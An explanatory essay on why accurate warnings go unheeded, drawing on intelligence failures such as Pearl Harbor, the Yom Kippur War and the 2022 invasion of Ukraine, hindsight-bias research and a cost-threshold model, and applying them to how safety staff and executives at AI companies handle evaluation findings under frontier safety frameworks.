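# Why accurate warnings go unheeded, and what that means for safety staff at AI companies

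## Warnings, responses and the gap between them

The warning–response problem is the question of why people who are warned of a harm they could prevent so often fail to prevent it. Scholars of intelligence and of conflict prevention have studied it mostly in governments, where the harms are wars, terrorist attacks and, more recently, pandemics and financial crises. It also arises in companies that build advanced AI systems, where safety staff look for hazards and executives must decide what to do about the ones they report.

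In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Alexander George and Jane Holl asked why governments had failed to prevent crises that experts foresaw. They concluded that the logic of warning, "the sooner the better", conflicts with leaders' preference for postponing hard choices, which they hold for reasons that go well beyond disbelief. An earlier warning gives leaders more opportunity to act but is also easier to put off. Better forecasting does not resolve this conflict and may make it worse, since better forecasts tend to come earlier. *Warning without response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, later described the same pattern, in which even robust early warning systems rarely prompt timely political action and few are connected to preventive measures.

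### What counts as a warning and as a response

Johnathan Proctor, a warning specialist on the US Joint Staff, found in *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) that American intelligence officers agree surprisingly little on what a warning is, despite decades of writing about it. He sorts the uses of the word into a mission, a mindset and a communication. This section uses the third sense, because only a communication can go unheeded. A *warning* here is a message to someone able to act, saying that a specified harm may occur and that there is still time to respond. Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, treated it as an axiom in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a worry in an analyst's head is not a warning. The definition also excludes messages to people with no power over the outcome and messages that arrive too late to be useful.

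A *foresight finding* is a reasoned judgment that a hazard may appear, made before any incident or test has shown it. It resembles what Proctor calls exploratory warning, the study of how threats are changing to inform strategy, planning and budgets. A foresight finding becomes a warning only when somebody sends it to a person who can act on it.

A *response* is any deliberate decision made because of a warning, including a decision to do nothing. This is broader than everyday usage, but a narrower definition would count every warning that a leader sensibly declined to act on as a failure. The *warning–response gap* is the failure of a received warning to produce a timely and proportionate response. It excludes warnings that never arrived, because failed delivery is a different problem with different remedies.

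### From detection to action

Responding to a hazard takes six steps. Someone has to detect a sign of the hazard, assess what it means, and communicate the result to a person with authority. That person then has to believe it, decide what to do, and get the organisation to act. In *Beyond the binary* (2025), Nikki Ikani, a political scientist at Leiden University, divides the process into three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers detection and assessment, the process dimension covers communication, and the political dimension covers what decision makers do with the message. She grades each from complete failure to full success, because a single verdict on the whole process doesn't show which part failed.

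Failures of detection are rarer than they look. Grabo noted that studies had often traced failures to poor analysis rather than poor collection, and that a bad assessment can cause a failure to detect. She argued that American forces at Pearl Harbor had reconnaissance that could have found the Japanese task force but did not make full use of it. Israel's failure to anticipate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 also looks like a failure of assessment. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, writing for KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London, report that Israeli services knew about training assaults on replicas of Israeli installations, daily drone activity, and Hamas's intention to raid Israel and abduct people. By one account, the services assumed that Hamas would avoid anything likely to provoke a counterattack.

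Communication can fail even when the analysis is excellent. In the summer of 2015, the US National Security Agency told the FBI that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. According to Ikani, the FBI agent who got the file was busy. In September he called the committee's switchboard, and the operator put him through to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. A second, stronger warning also failed to reach the top leadership. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. Ikani rates the analysis a full success but the process a significant failure.

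Whether decision makers believe a warning depends on their *receptivity*, which is their readiness to take it in and treat it as possibly true. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their European colleagues about Russian intentions. The warnings reached the EU's highest foreign policy forum, but many of those present discounted them because the ministers had a reputation as Russia hawks.

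A leader can also believe a warning but fail to decide what to do about it. US senators who investigated the 2016 election interference found that the Obama administration was receptive to the intelligence, but that officials debated courses of action without truly taking one. The failure can also come at the last step. Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise in 2016, identified poor information sharing between public bodies as a problem to fix, but the same problem hampered decisions when COVID-19 arrived.

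### Type A and Type B failures

Grønning and Stenslie also edited a 2024 book of 16 warning case studies, which Proctor reviewed for the CIA's journal in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025). The editors divide failures along the chain into two types. Type A covers detection, assessment and communication, where the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or to communicate a warning. Type B covers belief, decision and action, where the service warns but policymakers do not act. The warning–response gap roughly corresponds to Type B.

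More sensors, analysts or tests may fix a Type A failure but will do little for a Type B one. The distinction is also an attempt to settle who has to do the convincing. Henry Kissinger is supposed to have told an intelligence official, "You warned me, but you did not convince me", which blames the warner for the disbelief. The editors treat warning as a joint effort, and Proctor reads them as implying that an intelligence service's duty to persuade has limits.

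Proctor says that some cases don't fit the scheme. One reason is that large organisations have several layers of decision makers. In KCSI's account of October 2023, senior Israeli intelligence officers disregarded reports from their own services. That is a Type B failure from the viewpoint of a junior analyst whose boss ignored the warning, but Type A from that of a prime minister who never saw the reports. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone using the labels has to specify whose decision they mean. The two types also leave out false alarms that people act on, such as the American warnings of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

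### Two hard cases

Suppose a minister reads a warning, questions the analysts, weighs the chance of harm against the drawbacks of acting, and decides to do nothing. The editors write in the KCSI essay that a warning needs some response to succeed, but that a conscious and informed decision against countermeasures is enough. So they would not count this as a Type B failure, although the literal wording, "policymakers do not act", covers it. Ikani likewise counts it as political success when decision makers take a warning seriously and then dismiss it "on substance". On the definitions above, the minister has responded and there is no gap, so long as the decision was proportionate to what the minister knew at the time. That remains true if the harm then occurs, although hindsight makes it hard to see.

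The weakness of this reading is that anyone who ignored a warning can claim afterwards to have considered it, and in real cases it is often hard to tell whether they did. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders received warning but hesitated to mobilise, because mobilising might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would hurt the Israeli economy. These were substantial reasons, but Ikani still uses the episode to illustrate how political failure happens. To tell whether leaders weighed a warning and rejected it or were merely reluctant to act, investigators need evidence of who examined it, what they asked, and what they thought would change their minds.

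The minister may believe every word of the warning but have no option she can tolerate. Ikani's scale rates a lack of policy options as complete failure, alongside not understanding the warning at all. That rating is defensible for the whole process, since nobody acts to stop the harm, but it is misleading as a diagnosis because nobody failed to listen. Grønning and Stenslie ask less of the decision maker. They count the American and British warnings about Ukraine in 2022 as a success, although Russia still invaded, because leaders took the countermeasures they found available and appropriate. Ikani agrees about Ukraine, so they disagree only about leaders who have no options available.

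By the definition of the gap, if the minister cannot stop the harm but prepares for it, she has responded. If she does nothing, whether that counts as a gap depends on whether she could have taken some smaller measure. George and Holl proposed graduated responses to try to make sure that one would be available. Either way, the failure was in the decision, and a more persuasive warning would not have helped.

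### Who warns and who decides in an AI company

AI companies divide the work in a similar way. *Safety staff* are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's systems. Much of their evidence comes from *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as finding unknown security flaws, or how it behaves. The best-known decision is whether to release a model to the public, and with what safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on access. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

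OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is a good example. It requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches a High capability level, and during development as well for one that reaches a Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who assess a hazard can therefore do their part perfectly and still be overruled. Rejecting a recommendation counts as a response in the sense defined above, and whether a gap has opened depends on leadership's reasons.

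Anthropic has added other routes for warnings. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously notify a Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company was breaking the policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, and the trust can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports.

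These arrangements change quickly. In August 2026 Constantin, in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July; OpenAI says the team remains. A day later Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. There are also more decisions for warnings to inform. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. On that view, a warning can bear on training months before anyone discusses a release. Some warners now come from outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded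 assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### Foresight findings and failed tests

Here, a failed test means an evaluation that puts a model at or above a level for which the company has already promised a response. In a recent case, OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then concluded in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, after more evaluations, that it did. It found that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework already tied stronger safeguards to that level, so nobody had to come up with a reason to act, though leadership could still argue about the details.

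A member of the safety staff might work out, from the way models are improving, that the next one could manipulate voters on a large scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out capability tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but has no developed tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. That may well be right, but it means the employee has no defined capability level to cite before release and has to persuade people by argument alone.

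Part of the difficulty comes from how companies select risks. *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, on the developer website C# Corner, lists OpenAI's five criteria for prioritising a risk, one of which is that the risk be measurable. A foresight finding often concerns something that nobody can measure yet. The Preparedness Framework places such hazards in research categories, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as covering emerging risks that are poorly understood or lack adequate evaluation methods. Companies therefore usually respond to a foresight finding by developing a test. This is often reasonable, but it can also be a respectable way to postpone a hard choice, and the hazard may arrive before the test is ready.

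Failed tests also need interpretation. OpenAI describes its evaluations as proxies and says that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a holistic judgment of all the evidence. This leaves room for doubt and for pressure. The company has sometimes been cautious, treating a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. But a company can make such a judgment, either way, only if somebody has already set a threshold.

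In his research on intelligence, the political scientist Erik Dahl found that decision makers ask for more strategic warning (early and broad), but that tactical warning (late and specific) is what helps them prevent attacks. None of the 16 cases in Grønning and Stenslie's book contradicts him, according to Proctor, although one shows that early warning can work too. In that case, Norwegian intelligence warned that Russia was interested in buying companies to acquire sensitive technology, and lawmakers responded by giving the government broad powers to intervene in activities that threatened national security. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian buyer.

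## Judging whether an unheeded warning should have been heeded

Leaders can ignore an accurate warning without anyone having made a mistake. Whether they made one depends on how likely the harm looked at the time, among all the other things people were warning about, and on what they would have had to give up to act. This is hard to judge after the harm has happened, because the warning that described it now stands out, and it is easy to think that any competent person would have acted on it. Hindsight also affects how we judge warnings that were heeded. Norway's law on foreign acquisitions looks wise partly because a Russian buyer tried to buy Bergen Engines. Without that attempt, the same warning might now look like a false alarm and the law like excessive caution.

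### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The best-known study of the problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, asked why the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States when it had collected so much evidence about it. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack *signals*, and the mass of conflicting or irrelevant evidence *noise*. Several agencies had parts of the relevant evidence. Some of it was lost among indications that Japan would move south or into Siberia, some moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it. Other intelligence pointed to the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert.

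Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes the last days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the US Navy warned of a possible "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but its analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on Malaya. The Navy learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which diplomats often do when they expect to leave within days, but did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii. The Army did not tell the Navy about its theory that certain phrases in Japanese weather broadcasts would reveal the target. The theory produced nothing useful. In hindsight the code burning was a signal and the weather broadcasts were noise, but in early December both were just scraps of intelligence about secret Japanese communications. About an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a group of aircraft heading for the island. The officer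 on duty, Kermit Tyler, took them for American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

Noise doesn't excuse every failure to heed a warning. American war games had opened with a carrier strike on Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii wrote to Navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. Copple concludes that the United States had ample warning and kept looking for something clearer. But a commander couldn't know from a year-old memo which morning to put every gun crew on alert. The memo could have justified less demanding precautions, kept up for months, and a fair judgment of the commanders has to consider those too.

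### Hindsight bias

Wohlstetter remarked that signals look clear only after the event. Her book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he writes in *Judgment and Decision Making*, and he tested the idea in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

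Fischhoff made 24 comparisons over six runs with four different events. In every comparison, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For the passage about the British and the Gurkhas, students who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The outcome students were given also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned to be careful only after some sharp defeats, and students who believed the British had won found this much more relevant than those who believed the Gurkhas had.

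Such a rise need not be an error, since people can learn about a situation from its outcome. Fischhoff therefore asked a second set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and a third set to guess the answers of students who had not known it. The rise barely shrank, to 9.2 points in the second experiment and 8.7 in the third. People attribute what they know now to their past selves and to others, which is a serious problem for anyone investigating an ignored warning.

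The general finding of hindsight bias has a lot of support. A review, *Hindsight Bias* (2012), reported that more than 800 scholarly papers had featured it. Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had more mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.6 standard deviations. So the bias is probably real, but we can't assume that its size is always 10.8 points.

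Hindsight bias is also easy to overstate. In a chapter on intelligence post-mortems published by the CIA (1999), Richards Heuer reports that knowing an outcome roughly doubles its perceived probability, but Fischhoff's figure is for the odds. Doubling the odds of an event that seemed 25% likely takes it to 40%, not 50%. Heuer also thought it virtually impossible for people to recover their earlier state of mind, which may be too strong. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who had judged an outcome with hindsight lowered their estimates when instructed to judge it with foresight. However, Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that simply warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might.

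### The warnings that came to nothing

An inquiry usually starts from a disaster and works back to the warnings about it. Few people review warnings of disasters that never happened, so the warning that came true looks more impressive than it did among all the others. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, worried people told him war was coming, and each time he said it wasn't. "I was only wrong twice," he is supposed to have said. If he heard one such prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time, though he missed both world wars. A historian who looked only at the predictions of 1914 and 1939 would wrongly conclude that the people who predicted war were excellent forecasters.

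Failed warnings are hard to count, partly because some are too vague to score. Many of the warnings quoted about the 1994 genocide in Rwanda lack detail or credibility on a closer reading. Other warnings turn out false because people acted on them. If a country mobilises in time and the attacker calls off the attack, the predicted attack never happens, and as KCSI's essay points out, the intelligence service can then seem to have cried wolf.

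Still, even a rough count is better than none. If about one in ten warnings of a certain kind comes true, a typical warning of that kind has about a 10% chance of coming true. Whether 10% is enough to act on depends on the stakes.

### The action threshold

Suppose that a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × L. Acting costs *C*, whether or not the harm was really coming, and prevents a share *e* of the loss. The expected total after acting is therefore C + p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is better when this is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to

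p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

Acting on a warning is worth the cost when the probability of harm exceeds C / (e × L), the *action threshold*.

If acting costs 5 and would fully prevent a loss of 100, the threshold for acting is a 5% probability of that loss. If nine warnings in ten are false, a manager who acts on all ten spends 50 and avoids one loss of 100, so she comes out 50 ahead. If acting prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, and she breaks even by spending 50 to save 50. A less expensive measure can have a much lower threshold, even if it is imperfect. Spending 1 to prevent half the loss is worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

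The Foreign Office researcher missed the outbreak of war in two of 47 years, or about 4%. He would have been narrowly right to ignore the worriers every time if the threshold had been 5%. But a world war surely does far more than twenty times as much harm as many precautions, so the threshold for those precautions was much lower, and his accuracy did not justify rejecting them.

The formula counts costs and losses to everyone, but a leader who bears the cost of acting and little of the loss will have a higher private threshold. It also treats each warning separately, although a false alarm may change how people respond to the next warning. The inputs are often guesses, especially for a foresight finding, which may have no track record. But people rarely need to agree on p, only on whether it is above the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, safety staff at an AI company who think a new model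 has a 10% chance of causing some harm don't need to settle their disagreement with an executive who thinks the chance is 6%.

Hindsight bias matters most when a harm's estimated probability was close to the threshold for acting. If a harm seemed 3% likely beforehand and knowing the outcome doubled the odds a reviewer gave it, the reviewer would put it at nearly 6%. With a threshold of 5%, the reviewer would condemn a correct decision not to act.

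### Waiting for certainty

Leaders who did not act on a warning often say they were waiting for a clearer one. Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a meeting at which American military planners tried to define "unambiguous warning", meaning a sign of impending war that nobody could misread. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. She argues that commanders should plan to act on ambiguous evidence about an adversary's posture and readiness, rather than depend on receiving an unambiguous warning.

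One of her cases is the Yom Kippur War. Israel counted on 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough to call up its reserves and get them to the border. Egypt had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, partly to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops there. Shortly before the war it announced a call-up of reservists, then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel's intelligence chief was watching for preparations for a big air strike, which Egyptian doctrine required, but Egypt had decided to begin by crossing the canal on the ground. Israel ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack.

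Wirtz writes in *The key to intelligence success* that by the time things are clear, it is generally too late to act effectively. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, made the same point about people's readiness to rise to an occasion, in a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

The formula shows when leaders are right to wait. Waiting gives them a better idea of p but usually lowers e, because a late response prevents less. In the earlier example, the probability of harm is 10%, and acting now costs 5 and prevents the whole loss of 100. Suppose that after a week the manager would know for certain whether the harm was coming. She would then pay the 5 only if it was, which happens one time in ten, but she would also suffer whatever part of the loss a late response can't prevent. If e is now the share that the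 late response prevents, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (5 + 100 × (1 − e)). This is less than the cost of acting now as long as e is above 0.55.

Waiting can be reasonable if a late response would still be mostly effective and the delay will make the evidence clearer. Neither condition held for Israel in 1973, when mobilisation took days and Egypt was working to keep the evidence ambiguous. Analysts face a similar choice before leaders do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, considers an analyst who has seen some signals and must decide whether to alert the leader she advises or wait until she knows more.

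Copple argues for acting on ambiguous evidence, but both of her main cases ended in an attack, so they can't show the burden of acting when no attack is coming. If Israel had mobilised for every Egyptian exercise, it would have borne that burden year after year. Betts notes that the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, and no attack came in May.

### Over-reaction

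Acting when the probability is below the threshold is as much an error as doing nothing when it is above. Scholars have written less about unnecessary action, perhaps because a surprise attack leads to public inquiries while an unnecessary precaution mostly just costs money, though sometimes an enormous amount. KCSI argues that in extreme cases, such as the warnings of Iraqi weapons, a false alarm can do as much harm as a missed threat.

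When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, the authorities closed northern Europe's airspace. They relied on guidance that aircraft should avoid ash clouds of any concentration, which in effect set the threshold for action at zero. Within three days, daily flights had fallen by more than 80%. The closure disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. As the costs became clear, the authorities changed how they measured ash and reopened the airspace in stages, according to the concentration of ash.

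In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the mistake was in estimating L rather than p. The World Health Organization predicted the spread of the virus accurately but was slow to recognise that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many governments did more than the disease warranted. Experience with avian flu, a far more lethal virus, had shaped what experts expected. American central bankers also reasoned from their last crisis, but this led them to under-react. They had handled the bursting of the dotcom bubble and assumed they could handle a housing bust.

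Urging leaders to respond more readily to all warnings would therefore replace some errors with others. The problem gets worse when the possible loss is huge, because the threshold can then fall so low that almost any warning passes it. A government or company with twenty such warnings lacks the resources to act fully on each. It has to act first on those with the largest p × e × L relative to C. Someone who passed over a serious warning to deal with a more pressing one may have done nothing wrong.

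### Betts on why failures are inevitable

Betts was more pessimistic, arguing in 1978 that no reorganisation could prevent major intelligence failures. His premises were that the evidence is ambiguous, so analysts can't offer certainty, and that leaders cause most of the major failures. He said leaders often dismiss correct estimates and have little time to study the evidence themselves. Betts was briefly a low-level staff member of the US National Security Council, and even in that job he never had time to read all the relevant analyses.

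He also argued that the usual remedies create new errors. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the Yom Kippur War, officials disregarded raw warning signs because analysts had played down the chance of war in their finished analysis. A rule that corrects one of these mistakes encourages the other. Giving rival views an equal hearing also strengthens bad arguments along with good ones and leaves a non-expert to choose between experts.

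The last premise is that reforms decay, and Betts doubted that they achieved much to begin with. He lists six proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war and matches each with something the United States already had, but American intelligence had also failed over that war. From all this he concluded that failures will continue however well governments organise themselves. He held to this in his 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), the book says that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures and advises reformers to aim for incremental changes.

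The conclusion is probably true, but it is weaker than it sounds, because any fallible system that faces enough threats will eventually miss one, whether it misses them rarely or often. Dahl's finding that specific warnings and receptive leaders prevent attacks suggests that the failure rate can fall. For example, British authorities greatly increased surveillance after earlier attacks, and in 2006 they stopped an al-Qaeda plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Nobody can estimate a failure rate from failures alone, and the literature is mostly about failures. Proctor cites a complaint by Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph that intelligence case studies neglect successes.

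The premise about leaders fits some cases badly. Copple traces the surprise of 1973 largely to intelligence officers who were watching for the wrong preparations. Wirtz (*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, 2024) takes from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Hindsight may explain much of that paradox, because a large enough pile of reports will nearly always contain something that matches what happened.

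Even if some failures are inevitable, that doesn't excuse a particular decision. Some road accidents are inevitable too, but a driver who crashes while drunk is still at fault.

### A test for any field

An investigator who wants to know whether a failure to respond was a mistake can ask four questions.

1. What did the decision maker have in front of her? This includes warnings of other harms and earlier warnings of the same kind that proved false. Dated documents are better evidence than memories.
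2. How likely did the harm look then? If nobody wrote down an estimate, Heuer suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information. If it would, the evidence was ambiguous.
3. What could she have done, and at what cost? Small measures count as well as drastic ones, and so does waiting. Each has its own threshold, C / (e × L).
4. Was the probability clearly above the threshold for any of those measures? If so, doing nothing was a mistake, unless she had something more urgent to spend on. If it was clearly below, doing nothing was right, even though the harm occurred. If it was too close to call, reasonable people could have decided either way.

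In the Pearl Harbor case, Tyler does rather badly on this test. He had an innocent explanation for the aircraft on the radar, so an attack must have seemed unlikely to him. But he did not try to contact them by radio, which would have taken almost no effort, and even an hour's notice might have let some crews get to their guns. It is much harder to say whether the commanders in Hawaii should have kept all their forces on full alert from 27 November. That would have taken a lot of resources, and nobody could have told them how long they would have to keep it up.

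## Why decision makers discount warnings

When nobody acts on a warning that deserved action, people often say that the decision maker *discounted* it, meaning that she gave it less weight than the evidence justified. But they use the word for three different failures. A leader may disbelieve a warning because it conflicts with what she expects, or because she would lose something by believing it. Or she may believe it and still do nothing, which strictly speaking isn't discounting.

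Better evidence can correct a leader's mistaken expectation. It is less effective when the leader has a reason not to accept it, and it has no effect when the leader already agrees with the warning.

### Disbelief, costly belief and inaction

Mistaken expectations last partly because of confirmation bias. People readily accept evidence that fits their views and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, points out that some of this is unavoidable, since an analyst can't reconsider everything she knows about a country each time a new report comes in. But the habit does most damage while changes are still small, which is when early warning depends on noticing them. Unprecedented events are even harder to warn about, because people tend to think an event very unlikely if they can't picture how it would happen.

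Woocher also thinks warners are biased in the other direction. Describing a scenario in detail makes it seem more probable, and describing disasters is a warning analyst's job. So a leader who hears "20%" and thinks "10%" may be correcting an overestimate. Without a record of how accurate the analyst's past estimates were, it is hard to tell whether the leader is discounting the warning or interpreting it correctly.

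Korea in 1950 is the usual example of officials discounting a warning because believing it would have forced a hard choice. The United States had withdrawn its last combat troops from the South in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American defence perimeter in Asia that excluded South Korea. That spring, reports of a North Korean build-up near the border reached Washington. If officials had taken these as signs of an invasion, they would have had to choose between abandoning South Korea and reversing a policy they had just announced. It was easier to think that the North would not attack. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and within a week President Truman had ordered American ground troops to Korea.

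This reading fits George and Holl's argument that leaders prefer to postpone hard choices, but it is difficult to prove. Many American officials also thought that Moscow controlled the North and would not risk a war, and that expectation could have produced the same disbelief even if they had no wish to avoid a hard choice. A better test is to offer a leader a tolerable response without giving her any new evidence. If she then becomes convinced, she probably resisted the warning because of what believing it would have required of her.

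Leaders who believe a warning may still prefer to gamble. Prevention usually means accepting a small, certain loss now to avoid a larger, uncertain one later, and experiments have found that people tend to avoid the certain loss even when they risk losing much more. In the earlier example, spending 5 to remove a 10% chance of losing 100 is better on average, but many people would rather take the risk. Woocher suggests presenting prevention as an investment or pointing to its immediate gains, though he admits that this uses one bias to counter another.

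People are also bad at adjusting their response to the size of a harm. In one study, people said they would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil as to save 20,000 or 200,000. A leader who thinks this way could accept that a disaster is likely and still prepare for one a hundredth of the size.

Most reasons for not acting on a warning fall into three groups. Leaders may doubt the warning because it is vague or because the adversary has always been bluffing before. They may resist believing it because that would mean admitting that a current policy has failed. Or they may believe it but think the stakes are small, have more urgent crises to deal with, or fear that a modest intervention will draw them into a large one. Some leaders in this last group are right not to act, and a better forecast won't change the minds of those who are wrong.

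### The warnings about Ukraine

The months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are unusually useful for studying disbelief, because many governments received much the same warning and reacted differently. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reconstructs what American officials knew. In April 2021 they saw a Russian build-up near the border that might have meant a limited incursion or mere intimidation. By mid-October, when advisers briefed President Biden, intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images indicated something much bigger. Russian forces were stockpiling munitions and food. The advisers expected an attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would favour tanks. They expected two forces to come from the north and take Kyiv within days, and Russian military intelligence to eliminate President Zelensky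 and install a friendly government. British intelligence agreed that Russia was likely to attack.

The Americans then shared their warning widely. At a summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, briefed Zelensky in Glasgow on 2 November. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow to warn Putin of the consequences and came home thinking Putin had already decided to attack, although American officials kept saying into January that he had not. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. On 3 December the White House leaked a declassified document to the Washington Post, which reported that Russia was planning an offensive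 early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops.

French and German officials doubted the conclusion more than the facts. They could see the troops but thought there were too few to occupy Ukraine. Other allies took the build-up for an exercise or an attempt at coercion, and some feared that a strong NATO reaction would provoke the attack it was meant to deter. They pointed out that the Ukrainians themselves had doubts, remembered that American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq, and asked for more proof. The Americans and British provided some, but American agencies rarely share all their raw intelligence for fear of exposing sources.

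French military intelligence had followed the build-up in detail. It reasoned that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was right to expect heavy losses. American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000 by August 2023. But it wrongly assumed that Putin saw such losses as the French did. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

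Zelensky's doubts are harder to classify. He complained that the American information was not specific enough, and he asked why, if the danger was so urgent, Washington had not sent more advanced weapons much earlier. He also had a strong reason not to believe the warnings, or at least not to say he did. Talk of war was frightening investors, and in January he asked Biden to tone down the messaging. One estimate put the economic cost of the invasion scare at more than $15 billion. Zelensky later said chaos before the invasion would have made people flee and left the country easier to conquer. Jones writes that Ukrainian leaders did not dismiss the warnings but tried to prepare without wrecking the economy, but an intelligence adviser close to Zelensky said the president thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

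Ukraine's military leaders, who did not have to manage the economy, were more willing than its political leaders to believe the warnings. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, publicly predicted an attack in January or February. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but political leaders held him back. Leaders seem to have accepted the warnings more readily when doing so created fewer problems for them. Expectations mattered too. Even Ukrainian commanders thought the main attack would come in the eastern Donbas region, where they had been fighting since 2014, and Russia began the invasion with a 12 to 1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv.

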